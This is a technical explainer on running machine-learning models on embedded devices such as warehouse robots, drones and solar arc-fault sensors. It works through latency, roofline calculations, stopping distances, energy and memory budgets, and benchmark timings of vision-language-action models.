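# Running machine-learning models on embedded devices that act in the physical world

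## How a model on a device turns sensor readings into action

On-device inference means running a trained machine-learning model on a computer inside the machine that acts on the result. Inference is the step in which a trained model takes new input and produces a prediction or an action; training happens earlier and usually elsewhere. In offloaded inference, the machine instead sends its sensor data to a nearby server or the cloud and waits for the answer. Warehouse robots, cars, drones, medical pumps and some small sensors now run models on board. In all of them, the output controls a motor, a brake or a valve, so a late or wrong output has physical consequences.

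Running models on devices grew out of edge computing, which places computation near the people or machines that need it instead of in a distant data centre. In the late 1990s the company Akamai began keeping copies of web content on servers close to readers. Early mobile computing moved work off the device. In 1997 Brian Noble and colleagues ran speech recognition on a small mobile device by sending part of the computation to a nearby server, and phone assistants such as Siri later relied on the cloud. By the late 2010s researchers had shrunk neural networks enough to run some of them on microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers inside household appliances. A 2019 book by Pete Warden and Daniel Situnayake popularised the name of this field, TinyML. Robots that carry models with billions of parameters (the numbers set during training) came later.

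### One cycle of a warehouse robot

Amazon's stowing robot packs goods into fabric shelving with elastic bands across each bin to keep the contents in. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that had made more than 500,000 placements in one warehouse. Its cycle starts when a shelf unit arrives and four pairs of stereo cameras photograph it. Latency, the time from a sensor reading to the action that a computer calculates from it, is measured from this exposure. The calculation does not account for any movement after the exposure.

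Conventional code then prepares the images, mostly by cropping and shrinking them to the size that the network accepts. Shrinking removes detail that the network may need. NVIDIA's *Isaac ROS Object Detection*, the documentation of a robot software package, gives the example of a distant person who fills 64 by 16 pixels of a camera image. Halving the image's width and height leaves 32 by 8 pixels, a quarter as many, and a detector that would have found the person may now miss them. Amazon's system limits this loss by locating each bin in the full image first and then cropping tightly around it.

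The next step is inference, which uses four learned networks. The first outlines the bins (about 25 ms), the second marks the elastic bands (5 ms), the third outlines the items behind the bands (50 ms), and the fourth estimates depth as if the bands were not there (80 ms). Hudson and colleagues give these times for a desktop graphics card, which is easier to fit in a fixed workcell than in a small vehicle.

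Post-processing uses conventional geometry to turn the networks' outlines and distances into a flat frontal map of each bin. Hand-written rules then estimate the free space, for example by subtracting the widths of the items from the width of the bin. In an ordinary object detector, the equivalent step merges several boxes around the same object and drops the spurious ones. To pair a waiting item with a bin, the software relies partly on learned estimates of whether an attempt will succeed.

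After that, the code is conventional again. A planner picks one of a few fixed behaviours, such as sweeping the contents sideways with a metal plank, and looks up a collision-free path among roughly 300,000 that Amazon computed in advance. A lower-level control loop calculates motor commands 500 times a second, far more often than any of the four networks could run.

The division between learned and conventional parts differs from machine to machine. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes a robot boat for collecting floating waste in which both the detector and the controller are neural networks. The controller is very small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The boat's camera chain takes about 248 ms, of which extracting a glare-free picture from the raw sensor data takes 180 ms and the neural detector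 takes 43 ms. Each detection carries its exposure time so that software can correct for the boat's movement since then, provided the target hasn't moved. The motors add further delay. A microcontroller limits how fast the thrust commands can change, and going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds.

Designers can place one more piece of conventional code between the controller and the motors. The *Collision Monitor* in Nav2, an open-source navigation package, counts the laser or depth points that fall inside a zone around the robot. If the count exceeds a set number, it slows or stops the robot, whatever speed the controller has requested. It runs on an ordinary processor and has no safety certification. The autonomous forklift in *ADAPT* (2025) similarly stops if clustering its lidar points reveals an obstacle on a collision course, and it stays still until an operator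 intervenes. This standstill is its safe state, the condition a machine enters to limit harm.

### Three classes of hardware

Microcontrollers are the smallest of these computers. According to *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), they typically run at 40 to 400 MHz on a few milliwatts, often with only hundreds of kilobytes of memory on the chip, and the machine-learning systems on them often occupy 64 to 256 kB. The program has to fit in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and the intermediate results have to fit in working memory, which is scarcer. According to *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026), the software reuses the same block of working memory from layer to layer, so the amount a model needs depends on its peak use, which is between 76 and 254 kB in the paper's examples. A network with many modest layers may therefore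 need less working memory than a network with one large layer.

A sensor of this size can switch off a circuit by itself. Damaged wiring in a solar installation can produce an electric arc, which does not easily go out because direct current never passes through zero. The arc can reach 1,500 °C, according to Electronic Design's *Applying Edge AI to DC Arc Fault Detection (Part 1)*. In a reference design from Texas Instruments, a circuit measures and filters the current from a string of panels and feeds it to a neural network on a microcontroller. The purpose is to "identify and de-energize dangerous arcs", according to Texas Instruments' *Arc fault detection with Edge AI C2000 MCUs* (2024). Texas Instruments' *DC arc detection in solar applications with 10 times lower latency* lists a latency of about 1 ms for 1,024 samples taken at 250 kHz. The device takes longer to collect those samples,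 about 4 ms, than to process them.

That microcontroller already contains a small neural accelerator, a circuit built for the multiplications and additions that make up most of a network's computation. Larger chips of this kind can handle camera images. One of them, the GAP9, used in *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates* (2026), has 1.5 MB of main on-chip memory and performs up to 220 billion operations a second on less than 100 mW. An object detector in *An Efficient Ground-aerial Transportation System for Pest Control* (2025) runs on the same chip and takes 147 ms per image, but it needs 1.8 MB, so it also has to use external memory. *BlankSkip* (2026) uses a 27-gram drone with two chips. A microcontroller estimates the drone's position and drives its motors, while an earlier chip of the GAP family processes the camera images, so the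 drone can balance in the air without waiting for the vision network.

Robot computers such as NVIDIA's Jetson boards form the top class. Their main processor and graphics processor share one memory, which ranges from 8 GB on the entry-level Orin Nano to 128 GB on the Jetson AGX Thor. The 8 GB is enough for the two-armed robot in *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026). The Thor has about half a million times the memory of a 256 kB microcontroller and draws 40 to 130 watts. One commercial vehicle with a Jetson board is the MiR1200, a driverless pallet jack. According to Robotics 24/7's *MiR launches AI-enabled MiR1200 pallet jack*, its Jetson AGX Orin combines data from four depth cameras and a lidar to find pallets and avoid obstacles, and the vehicle then picks up the pallet and delivers it.

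### Vision-language-action models and action chunks

Amazon's robot needs a separate model for each question about the scene. A vision-language-action (VLA) model replaces most of that chain with one network. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines a VLA model as one that takes camera images, the robot's own state and an instruction in words, and outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movements that the controller carries out before it calls the model again. The 18 open models in the benchmark produce chunks of 5 to 50 actions and have 0.45 to 8 billion parameters.

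Producing actions in chunks makes slow models usable. Xu and colleagues measure speed against a simulator that executes 20 actions a second, or one every 50 ms. If an inference takes time *T* and yields *H* actions, the model keeps up when *T*/*H* is below 50 ms. If an inference takes 500 ms, for example, a chunk of 50 actions works out to 10 ms per action, which is well within the limit. A chunk of 8 works out to 62.5 ms per action, so the arm runs out of actions before the next chunk is ready.

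A model that keeps up in this sense can still react too late. A chunk of 50 actions lasts two and a half seconds, and if somebody moves the target early in that time, the remaining movements aim at the wrong place unless the software discards them and calls the model again. The deadline is the latest moment at which an action is still useful or safe. It depends on the world, and a longer chunk does not extend it. A good average latency is not enough to meet a hard deadline, because latency varies from one inference to the next (called jitter) and even the slowest inference must finish in time.

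One response is to use separate models for fast and slow work. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes NanoVLA, in which a large vision-language model handles the reasoning and a much lighter network makes the frequent control decisions.

### Offline and closed-loop tests

An offline test scores a model on recorded data, so the model's outputs do not affect its next input. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a real or simulated machine, and each action affects what the sensors detect next.

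Hudson and colleagues, for example, had hand-written rules for estimating free space in a bin and also trained a network to do the same job. Offline, the network was clearly more accurate, with a typical error of about 2.5 cm against 4.0 cm for the rules. But it was not part of the warehouse deployment, so nobody can tell from this gain how many more items per hour the robot would have stowed. In the warehouse, an overestimate makes the robot push goods around needlessly and rearranges the bin that the cameras photograph next, and a test on recorded pictures doesn't include these effects.

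A model on a moving robot does not necessarily control its motion. For *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection*, Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg (2026) built a small warehouse robot with a neural object detector on a Jetson Nano. The detector does not influence how the robot moves. Conventional code follows a black line on the floor, and a simple ultrasonic sensor stops the motors when an obstacle comes within 4 cm. This separation suits their experiment, which concerns how the detector uses the hardware, but the results cannot show how a detection error would affect driving.

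### Reasons for keeping the model on the machine

Of the reasons to run a model on the device, avoiding delay is the most specific to machines that move. Xu and colleagues point out that a robot may keep executing earlier commands while objects around it change position. Sending sensor readings to a server and waiting for a reply makes them even older by the time the robot acts.

Bandwidth matters most for cameras. In the factory system described in *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025), fifteen ceiling cameras each send ten small images and one large image a second to a compute cluster. At three bytes per pixel, the total is about 3.8 gigabits a second before compression, a heavy load for a shared wireless link. Energy and cost favor onboard computing less clearly. Radio transmission and onboard computing both drain a battery. An owner buys an onboard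 computer once but pays continually for server time and mobile data. However, this factory saves money by using robots without cameras or lidar and by having each graphics processor in the cluster serve up to 25 cameras.

A machine that depends on a server also needs a plan for when the connection fails. The four robots in *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (2026) have had their sensors removed and follow speed commands sent over Wi-Fi. If the commands cease, such a robot can keep blindly following the last one or stop. Stopping is the obvious choice for a slow vehicle on a warehouse floor, but a drone in the air doesn't have that option, and stopping may be dangerous for a car in fast traffic. The ceiling-camera factory keeps a safety radar and a bumper stop on each robot, so that protection stays on the machine.

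A model that runs on the device doesn't need a network connection to work. *LiteVLA-Edge* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) runs a small VLA model entirely offline on a Jetson Orin-class computer at about 150 ms per cycle, and Grover and colleagues cite Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device, which controls two arms without a network. The connection can still matter for safety. The waste-collecting boat runs its models on board, but its operators start, stop and monitor it over Wi-Fi. If that link failed, the boat could presumably keep steering while its operators had no way to stop it remotely.

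Images that never leave a device cannot leak from a server, which is the privacy argument for running the model there. *TinyAC* (2025) sketches a small camera that classifies what is in front of it and transmits only the results. This helps, but the results can be sensitive too, and one of the suggested uses is tracking the presence of workers. Models also need training data, which often comes from the same cameras. Amazon refined its networks with hand-labelled images from the workcells. Pasandideh and colleagues ran their detector on the robot, but they trained it on a cloud service and put the 1,489 training images on a public website. Though nothing suggests that those images were private, the example shows that running inference on the device controls only one of the routes by which data can leave. The others depend on the maker's rules on stored video, retraining and remote access.

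The main counter-argument is that large models do not fit in a device's memory. Grover and colleagues give the example of OpenVLA, a VLA model with seven billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take about 14 GB, which approaches or exceeds the memory a Jetson Orin NX has left after the operating system and sensor data. The objection is much weaker for the most expensive boards, since Xu and colleagues ran all 18 of their models on a Thor, including several larger than OpenVLA. It still holds for light, cheap and battery-powered machines, and for the far larger models in data centres. A common compromise is to run the large model on a server for planning and a compressed one on the machine for tasks that cannot wait.

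### What each kind of evidence can show

A calculation can rule out a design before anyone builds it, for instance by showing that the hardware cannot read the model from memory in time. Bench measurements give the actual timing on a given computer with no robot body attached. Offline tests measure how much accuracy a smaller or converted model loses on recorded data. Robot trials test whether the task still succeeds once errors and delays affect the next input, but they cover few places and a limited number of attempts. Experimenters can inject faults to study failures that are too rare to wait for, though they choose the faults themselves. A mathematical proof covers all cases, but only if its assumptions hold. Records of devices in use show how often things go wrong in ordinary conditions, but seldom why. An accident investigation can explain a single event in detail but provides little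 information about how often such events happen. Regulatory evidence shows what a maker had to demonstrate before putting a machine into service.

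## Calculations of speed, energy and reaction distance

A model's size and a computer's data sheet are enough to calculate the shortest time in which the model could run on that computer. Real software takes longer, so a calculated time within the deadline does not prove that the machine will meet it. With a few more published numbers, similar arithmetic gives how far a machine moves before it reacts and how long its battery lasts.

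### The roofline bound

To carry out one operation of a neural network, such as multiplying a table of weights (the model's parameters) by a set of inputs, a processor has to fetch numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the minimum time:

time ≥ max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes / memory bandwidth)

*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) proposed drawing this bound as a chart. The line slopes upward for memory-bound operations, which are limited by memory bandwidth, then runs flat for compute-bound operations, which are limited by the arithmetic rate. The two parts meet where the number of operations per byte equals the arithmetic rate divided by the bandwidth.

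The VLA model π0 from Physical Intelligence, for example, has a vision encoder with 0.4 billion weights, a language model with 2 billion and an "action expert" with 0.3 billion. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk of 50 actions in ten steps. Every step uses all of the action expert's weights. The fast memory inside the processor is much too small to hold them, so the processor has to read them from main memory ten times for each chunk.

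At two bytes each, 0.3 billion weights take up 0.6 GB. A Jetson Thor reads 270 GB a second, so reading the weights takes about 2.2 ms for one pass and about 22 ms for ten. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition for each of the 50 actions, which makes 30 billion operations per pass and 300 billion for all ten. At 400 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic takes 0.75 ms, so the arithmetic circuits are idle for about 97% of the time.

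Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculate 26.2 ms for the same part of the model. Their tool, NVIDIA's VLA-Perf, also counts data other than the weights. At each step, the action expert reads results that the language model has stored. These results total about 15 MB, based on the published dimensions, and reading them adds roughly half a millisecond over ten steps. Moving intermediate results in and out of memory presumably accounts for most of the remaining gap.

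Fetching fewer bytes from memory would reduce the latency, but a faster arithmetic unit would hardly help. Storing the weights in 8 bits would cut the 22 ms to about 11 ms, as would halving the number of refinement steps. Longer chunks add little time, because the processor can apply each weight it fetches to more actions. Jiang and colleagues calculate that on a B100, a data-centre processor, going from 50 to 250 actions lengthens the action expert's time by only 40%. Older VLA designs that produce one number at a time are slow because they must fetch the weights again for each number. With 14 numbers per action and 50 actions, such a model needs 700 passes, and its calculated latency on a B100 is 328 ms, compared with 3.2 ms for π0.

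VLA-Perf assumes 400 trillion operations a second for Thor, which may be too high. NVIDIA advertises up to 2,070 trillion, but that is for 4-bit numbers and includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Its figure for 8-bit numbers, without counting skipped multiplications, is 517 trillion. If the rate halves again at 16 bits, it is about 260 trillion. This would change almost nothing for π0, because all three of its parts would stay memory-bound on Thor. The corner of the roofline would move from about 1,480 operations per byte to about 960, and even the language model, the most arithmetic-heavy part, performs only 543.

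### VLA-Perf's results

VLA-Perf applies the roofline formula to every operation in a model, then adds up the resulting times and the time for any network transfers. This requires no robot or working software, so Jiang and colleagues could also estimate the speed of models that nobody has built. They call 10 inferences a second acceptable and 100 high-performance, since ordinary cameras deliver 24 to 60 images a second.

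On a Thor, the vision encoder takes 6.1 ms, the language model 20.3 ms and the action expert 26.2 ms. The total of 52.6 ms allows 19 inferences a second. On a B100, the whole model takes 3.2 ms, which allows 314 inferences a second. The B100's arithmetic rate is only 4.4 times the Thor's, but its memory is 30 times as fast, and the action expert runs 29 times as fast on the B100.

Inference speed is roughly inversely proportional to model size. A hypothetical version of π0 with 9.1 billion weights reaches 3.9 inferences a second on Thor, and one with 16.7 billion reaches 2.1. Using past observations also slows inference. If π0 used its last 100 observations, Thor would manage 8.1 inferences a second, and with 1,000 it would manage 1.3. These figures are best cases, so none of these designs can reach 10 inferences a second on Thor unless the model is compressed or otherwise changed.

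For offloaded inference, the tool adds a transfer time in each direction:

transfer time = network latency + bytes / network bandwidth

The published results imply that a robot connected to a B100 over 4G uploads about 46 kB per inference, around a tenth of the size of three uncompressed camera images. The network latency is 25 ms, the upload takes 20 ms at 19 megabits a second, inference takes 3 ms, and the reply takes 25 ms, for a total of 73 ms. With uncompressed images, the upload alone would take about 190 ms, so the total depends heavily on compression. The formula does not include the time that compression takes.

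| Where π0 runs | Calculated latency |
|---|---|
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 52.6 ms |
| B100 over 10-gigabit Ethernet | 3.3 ms |
| B100 over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms |
| B100 over 5G | 27.8 ms |
| B100 over 4G | 73.0 ms |
| B100 in a distant data centre, reached over 4G | 273.4 ms |

A server is therefore usually faster than the device unless the network is poor. Even a desktop graphics card reached over Wi-Fi is faster than Thor. Splitting the model, with the language part on the server and the action expert on the robot, works poorly because the robot has to download the language model's stored results, which takes 258 ms over 5G.

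The robot can also send new images before the previous answer has arrived. On the worst connection in the table, this raises the rate from 3.7 to 50.5 inferences a second. Each answer is still based on images that are 273 ms old, so the robot gets instructions more often but does not react any sooner.

The finding that servers are faster applies only to typical speed, because the network formula uses one fixed latency for each connection and leaves out jitter, lost data and outages. A 5G link that usually has a latency of 28 ms but freezes for two seconds every hour would look the same in the table as one that never freezes. Jiang and colleagues also leave out camera and motor delays, and they assume that each model is accurate enough for its task, so they report no success rates. They studied robot arms, and note that running the model on board is often a higher priority for driving and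 drones.

The other weakness is that real software can run slower than the calculated limit. Jiang and colleagues checked their tool against a version of π0 that other researchers had tuned for a desktop RTX 4090 graphics card. With one camera, the calculated time was 14.7 ms and the measured time was 20.0 ms; with three cameras, the times were 30.4 ms and 36.8 ms. The agreement is decent, but the software was unusually good and the card has fast memory. On Thor, *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 448 ms for π0 before software optimisation, about 8.5 times the calculated limit.

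### Reaction and braking distance

A machine moving at speed *v* covers a reaction distance of *v* × *t* during a latency *t*. Braking at a constant deceleration *a* then takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds a braking distance of *v*²/(2*a*).

On a Jetson Orin, the small LiteVLA-Edge model of Williams and colleagues has a latency of about 150 ms, while the much larger π0.5, a successor of π0, had a latency of 1.4 seconds before Yang and colleagues optimised it. Suppose a warehouse vehicle travels at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s². Its braking distance is 1.13 m whichever model it runs. The reaction distance is 0.23 m at 150 ms and 2.1 m at 1.4 seconds, so the vehicle needs about 1.35 m or 3.2 m to stop. At twice the speed, the reaction distance doubles but the braking distance quadruples to 4.5 m, so a faster computer reduces the total stopping distance by a smaller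 proportion.

A designer can also run the calculation backwards. If the sensor can detect an obstacle at distance *d*, the machine must stop within *d*. Setting *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) equal to *d* and solving for the speed gives

*v* = *a* × (√(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *t*)

*Roofline Model for UAVs* (Krishnan, Wan and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to choose computers for drones. In its example, a drone can brake at 50 m/s² and its sensor has a range of 10 m. The drone can safely fly at about 9 m/s with one decision a second and at 31 m/s with a hundred. Even an infinitely fast computer would allow only about 32 m/s. This chart therefore has a corner too, beyond which faster computing adds almost nothing and only stronger braking or a better sensor helps. A heavier computer can lower the safe speed, because the same rotors must slow down more mass.

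Krishnan and colleagues flight-tested four drones built on the same type of frame, with different computers and added weights. The predictions were off by 5.1% to 9.5%. Most such calculations have weaker support, though these tests covered only a few drones of one type.

When the sensor, computer and controller work in parallel, the paper's model uses the interval between decisions as the reaction time. That interval measures how often the machine decides, but the distance it needs to react depends on how old its information is. If each of the three stages takes 50 ms, the drone makes 20 decisions a second, but each decision uses a reading that is 150 ms old. In the formula for the example drone, 50 ms gives a safe speed of 29 m/s, while 150 ms gives 25 m/s. An obstacle may also appear just after a reading, which adds up to another 50 ms and lowers the safe speed to as little as 23 m/s.

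### Separation distance from people

So far the obstacle has stood still. Around industrial machines, people walk toward the danger while the machine is still reacting. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the standard ISO 13855, sets out how far from a hazard a safeguard such as a light curtain has to be. Engineers long knew its formula as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

where *S* is the separation distance, *K* the speed at which a person approaches, *T* the response time of the whole system, and *C* an allowance for how far a hand or body can get past the sensor before triggering it. The 2024 edition divides *C* into two supplements. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, one is for reach and the other for things like measurement uncertainty and fading brakes. *K* is 1.6 m/s for a walking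 person and 2 m/s for a moving arm.

For a walking person, a latency of 150 ms adds 0.24 m to the separation distance, and a latency of 1.4 s adds 2.24 m. *T* also includes the machine's stopping time, because it runs until the danger has ended. If an arm needs 0.5 s to stop, the person covers another 0.8 m. This brings *K* × *T* to 1.04 m and 3.04 m, before any supplement.

Because a vehicle can also move toward the person, the new edition adds the distance that the machine itself travels. The warehouse vehicle from the earlier example brakes for 1.5 seconds, so with a latency of 150 ms, *T* is 1.65 seconds. In that time a person walks 2.64 m and the vehicle moves 1.35 m, for a total of about 4 m. With a latency of 1.4 seconds, the total is 7.9 m, which is probably wider than many warehouse aisles.

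The comparison is an illustration, since the standard deals with devices such as light curtains, laser scanners and pressure mats, and does not list VLA models. The standard also applies only to people aged 14 and over and does not consider running, jumping or falling.

ISO defines response time as a maximum, and Pilz explains that people measuring *T* on a new machine use the highest of ten measurements. This method seems reasonable for a brake whose timing barely varies, but it suits learned software badly. If one response in a hundred is much slower than the rest, ten measurements have only about a 10% chance of including a slow one.

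### Radio energy and computing energy

A small battery-powered sensor usually either transmits a picture or sound recording or analyses it on the spot. The energy of a transmission is the radio's power multiplied by its time on air. *Dual-Radio BLE-LoRa Hierarchical Mesh for Infrastructure-Free Emergency Communication* (2026) calculates this energy from data sheets. A Bluetooth message uses 8 mW for 16 ms, or 0.128 mJ. A message over LoRa, a slow, long-range radio, uses 50 mW for 370 ms, or 18.5 mJ.

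Energy use measured on a complete device is much higher. Karic, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes*, recorded the current drawn by small boards with an ESP32-S3 microcontroller. With the same LoRa range setting and transmission power, sending a one-byte result took 35.7 microwatt-hours (µWh), or about 129 millijoules, which is roughly seven times the data-sheet figure. The comparison is inexact because the messages and boards differ, and the measurement covers the whole board while the calculation covers only the transmitter. Waking up and listening for replies brought the total to 66 µWh.

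In one comparison of complete cycles for a camera that looks for plant disease, taking a picture used 31 µWh. Sending it as a 20 kB file over LTE-M, a mobile network for low-power devices, used 591 µWh, whereas classifying it on the microcontroller used about 53 µWh. After classifying the picture, the device still had to report the result, and sending even a single byte over LTE-M used 421 µWh, mostly while waiting for the network to release the connection. With the same radio, local inference therefore reduced the energy per cycle only from 622 to about 505 µWh.

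The larger saving comes from sending a short result over LoRaWAN, the network standard built on LoRa, instead of sending a picture. LoRaWAN cannot practically carry pictures, because its messages hold at most 222 bytes and its rules restrict transmission to less than 1% of the time. Sending only the result reduces the energy per cycle to around 150 µWh. Sending the picture over LTE-M takes 4.2 times as much. If the device reports only one result in ten, the average falls to 90 µWh per cycle. A fair comparison is a camera that stores ten pictures and uploads them together, which uses 247 µWh per picture. The delay is acceptable for a crop survey, but not when a server has to decide immediately whether to close a valve.

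Battery life is the usable energy divided by the average power, including sleep. Karic and colleagues assume a 12.95 watt-hour cell, three quarters of which is usable, and a sleep power of 37.5 µW. With one picture an hour, local inference with LoRaWAN extends the calculated life from 1.2 to 5.9 years. With one picture a day, the calculated life rises from 14.7 to 25.3 years, a smaller factor because sleep then uses most of the energy. A lithium cell would probably age beyond use long before 25 years.

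The energy a chip uses for computing is its power multiplied by time, so the fastest chip doesn't necessarily use the least energy. The review *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (2026) reports a benchmark of one model on seven devices. A board with an ESP32 chip used about 22 times less energy per work cycle than the fastest microcontroller, mainly because it drew less power both asleep and during inference.

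### A memory budget for a microcontroller

A model must fit in the device's memory before its speed, energy use or reaction distance matters. The board that Karic and colleagues used for inference has 512 KB of fast working memory and 8 MB of slower memory. The bird-recognition version of MobileNetV2, one of their image classifiers, takes up 10.2 MB before quantization to 8 bits and 2.6 MB after. The weights can stay in flash memory, so the intermediate results are the tighter constraint.

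A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes 151 kB at one byte per value. MobileNetV2's first layer turns it into 32 maps of 112 by 112 values, which take another 401 kB. Both have to be in memory at the same time, and their total of 552 kB exceeds the 524 kB of fast memory. A little later the network produces 96 maps of the same size, which alone need 1.2 MB. The model can run on this board only because of the additional memory.

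Memory use falls with the square of the picture's width, so shrinking the picture helps. At 96 by 96 pixels, the 96 maps need 221 kB and the 16 maps from which the network calculates them need 37 kB. On a microcontroller with 256 KB, that would leave about 4 kB for the rest of the program, so the designer needs a narrower network as well as a smaller picture. Models that process sound can be much easier to fit, and the bird-song classifier of Karic and colleagues has only 63 KB of weights.

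### Battery life of a mobile robot

A robot's working time is its battery's energy divided by the sum of all the power it draws, so the effect of the computer depends on what the rest of the robot consumes. With a 500 watt-hour battery, the size that Yang and colleagues use in their comparison, and a Jetson Thor at either end of its power range, the results are:

| Average power of the rest of the robot | No computer | Computer at 40 W | Computer at 130 W |
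|---|---|---|---|
| 30 W | 16.7 h | 7.1 h | 3.1 h |
| 100 W | 5.0 h | 3.6 h | 2.2 h |
| 400 W | 1.3 h | 1.1 h | 0.9 h |

NVIDIA lets the user choose the power setting, but the setting is an upper limit, and a computer that finishes its work early draws less. The computer can still account for most of a light robot's energy use but little of a heavy one's. Yang and colleagues report that an RTX 4090 can shorten battery life by a factor of six compared with a Jetson Orin. At the maximum ratings of 450 and 50 watts, this is true only if the rest of the robot draws about 30 watts. In a robot that needs 400 watts to move, replacing the Orin with the 4090 would cut the working time by slightly less than half.

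Working time is also the wrong measure if a faster computer lets the robot move faster. In the middle row of the table, raising the computer's power from 40 to 130 watts increases the total from 140 to 230 watts. The robot still covers more ground per charge if its safe speed rises by more than 64%, assuming that moving faster takes no extra power. Drones use energy just to stay in the air, so saving power on the computer can be badly counterproductive. Krishnan and colleagues calculate that an accelerator designed purely for low power would cut a very small drone's safe speed by a factor of 4.3 because it would process data too slowly.

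## Timing measurements on embedded hardware

Timing the software on the board that will run it includes delays that a roofline calculation leaves out. The test feeds recorded camera images to the software and measures how long the computer takes to output actions. A hundred repetitions usually give a good estimate of the typical latency, but the slowest inferences, which matter most when a machine has a deadline, are much harder to observe.

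### Latency of 18 VLA models

For VLA-HWBench, Xu and colleagues timed 18 open VLA models on a Jetson AGX Thor and on a computer with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 chip. The AMD computer's memory is almost as fast as the Thor's, but its GPU (graphics processor) has less than a quarter of the arithmetic rate. Every model received the same input: two camera images of 256 by 256 pixels, the robot's state and an instruction. One model can generate actions in two ways, so there were 19 configurations. For each, they took the median of 20 to 100 timed inferences, with optional speed-ups switched off.

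On Thor, median inference times ranged from 77 ms for the model X-VLA to 6.3 seconds for VLA-0. On the AMD chip, they ranged from 114 ms to 17.9 seconds. Ten configurations on Thor and nine on the AMD chip produced actions at least as fast as a 20 Hz controller uses them. They could do this only because each inference produced a chunk of several actions, since no configuration on either computer finished an inference in under 50 ms.

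Model size predicted latency poorly. The number of parameters explained 9% of the variance in latency on Thor and 15% on the AMD chip. The smallest model, SmolVLA, has 0.45 billion parameters and takes 191 ms on Thor, while SimpleVLA-RL has 17 times as many parameters and takes 129 ms.

Many models generate actions in a series of steps, each of which needs the result of the step before, so a GPU cannot run the steps in parallel even though it can do thousands of calculations at once. Generating the actions therefore takes roughly *N* × *t*, where *N* is the number of steps and *t* is the time per step. SimpleVLA-RL generates its whole chunk of actions in a single pass, while SmolVLA refines its chunk in about ten steps of 14.5 ms. VLA-0 writes its actions as decimal numbers, one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and needs 208 tokens. At about 30 ms per token, that takes 6.2 seconds,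 or 99% of its latency.

The cleanest comparison is within MolmoAct2, which can generate actions in two ways. With the same weights, it takes 553 ms when it refines a chunk and 1,275 ms when it generates tokens.

Latency also depends on how long each step takes. Judging by their stage times, X-VLA and InternVLA-A1.5 both take about ten steps, but a step takes 4.9 ms in X-VLA and 107 ms in InternVLA-A1.5. Shrinking a model may still reduce latency. Jiang and colleagues calculated that latency grows roughly in proportion to size when the design stays the same. The models in VLA-HWBench differ in design as well as size, so its results don't isolate the effect of size.

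### CPU preprocessing after optimization

Xu and colleagues split each inference into seven stages. The CPU (main processor) resizes the images and converts the instruction into tokens, and the software copies both to the GPU. The GPU then encodes the images, runs the language model on the images and instruction together, and generates the actions. The CPU converts the actions into the robot's own units. The seventh "stage" is any time the other six do not account for.

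The researchers then optimized two of the models on Thor. For π0.5, compiling the model cut the number of commands that the CPU sends to the GPU from about 13,000 to 15, which made inference 2.5 times as fast. Specialized software sped up inference by a further factor of 1.8, and storing the weights in 4 or 8 bits sped it up by another factor of 1.6. Together, these changes cut the latency from 318 to 44 ms. These figures are for chunks of 10 actions. The unoptimized model takes 405 ms for its usual chunk of 50.

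The latency of the other model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, fell from 119 to 46 ms. None of the changes shortened its CPU preprocessing, whose share of the latency grew from 12% to 39%. The preprocessing now takes about 18 ms, so a faster GPU alone could not bring the latency below that. About a third of this time is spent waking worker threads, because the CPU's 14 cores enter a deep idle state while the GPU is busy. Running the preprocessing on a single thread avoids the wake-ups. The rest is spent on ordinary serial code, which the AMD computer's CPU runs five times as fast.

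The optimized refinement steps take 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as the roofline minimum, so the hardware is now the main limit for this stage. However, the specialized software with 4-bit weights exists for only two of the 18 models, and only on the Jetson. Compiling can also change what the robot does. Two separately compiled copies of π0.5 gave opposite gripper commands at least once over 11 test images, and a timing benchmark cannot measure whether the robot would still have finished its task.

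### Other measurements of VLA models

Published latencies for the same model on the same board can differ widely. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 246 ms for π0 on a Thor, while Yang and colleagues reported 448 ms before optimization. Part of the gap may come from the number of refinement steps, because Zhou and colleagues describe π0 as taking four, while its usual setting is ten. Zhou and colleagues also measured 921 ms for π0 on the older Jetson AGX Orin.

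In Zhou and colleagues' measurements, Diffusion Policy, which has fewer than a billion parameters, ran more slowly than the much larger π0 because it takes 100 steps. They also measured energy with a physical power meter. When running π0, the Thor was 2.4 times slower than a desktop RTX 4090 but used slightly more than half the energy.

Jung, Moon and colleagues (2027) used a stricter standard in *Beyond LLM Serving*, a paper accepted for a conference in April 2027. They argue that tasks with a lot of physical contact need about 30 control cycles a second, which leaves 33 ms for each. The four main models they timed took 117 to 396 ms on an RTX 4090 and 304 ms to 2.6 seconds on an AGX Orin. They also timed OpenVLA, which outputs a single action as seven numbers, one after another. It took 210 ms on the RTX 4090, including 141 ms for the last six numbers.

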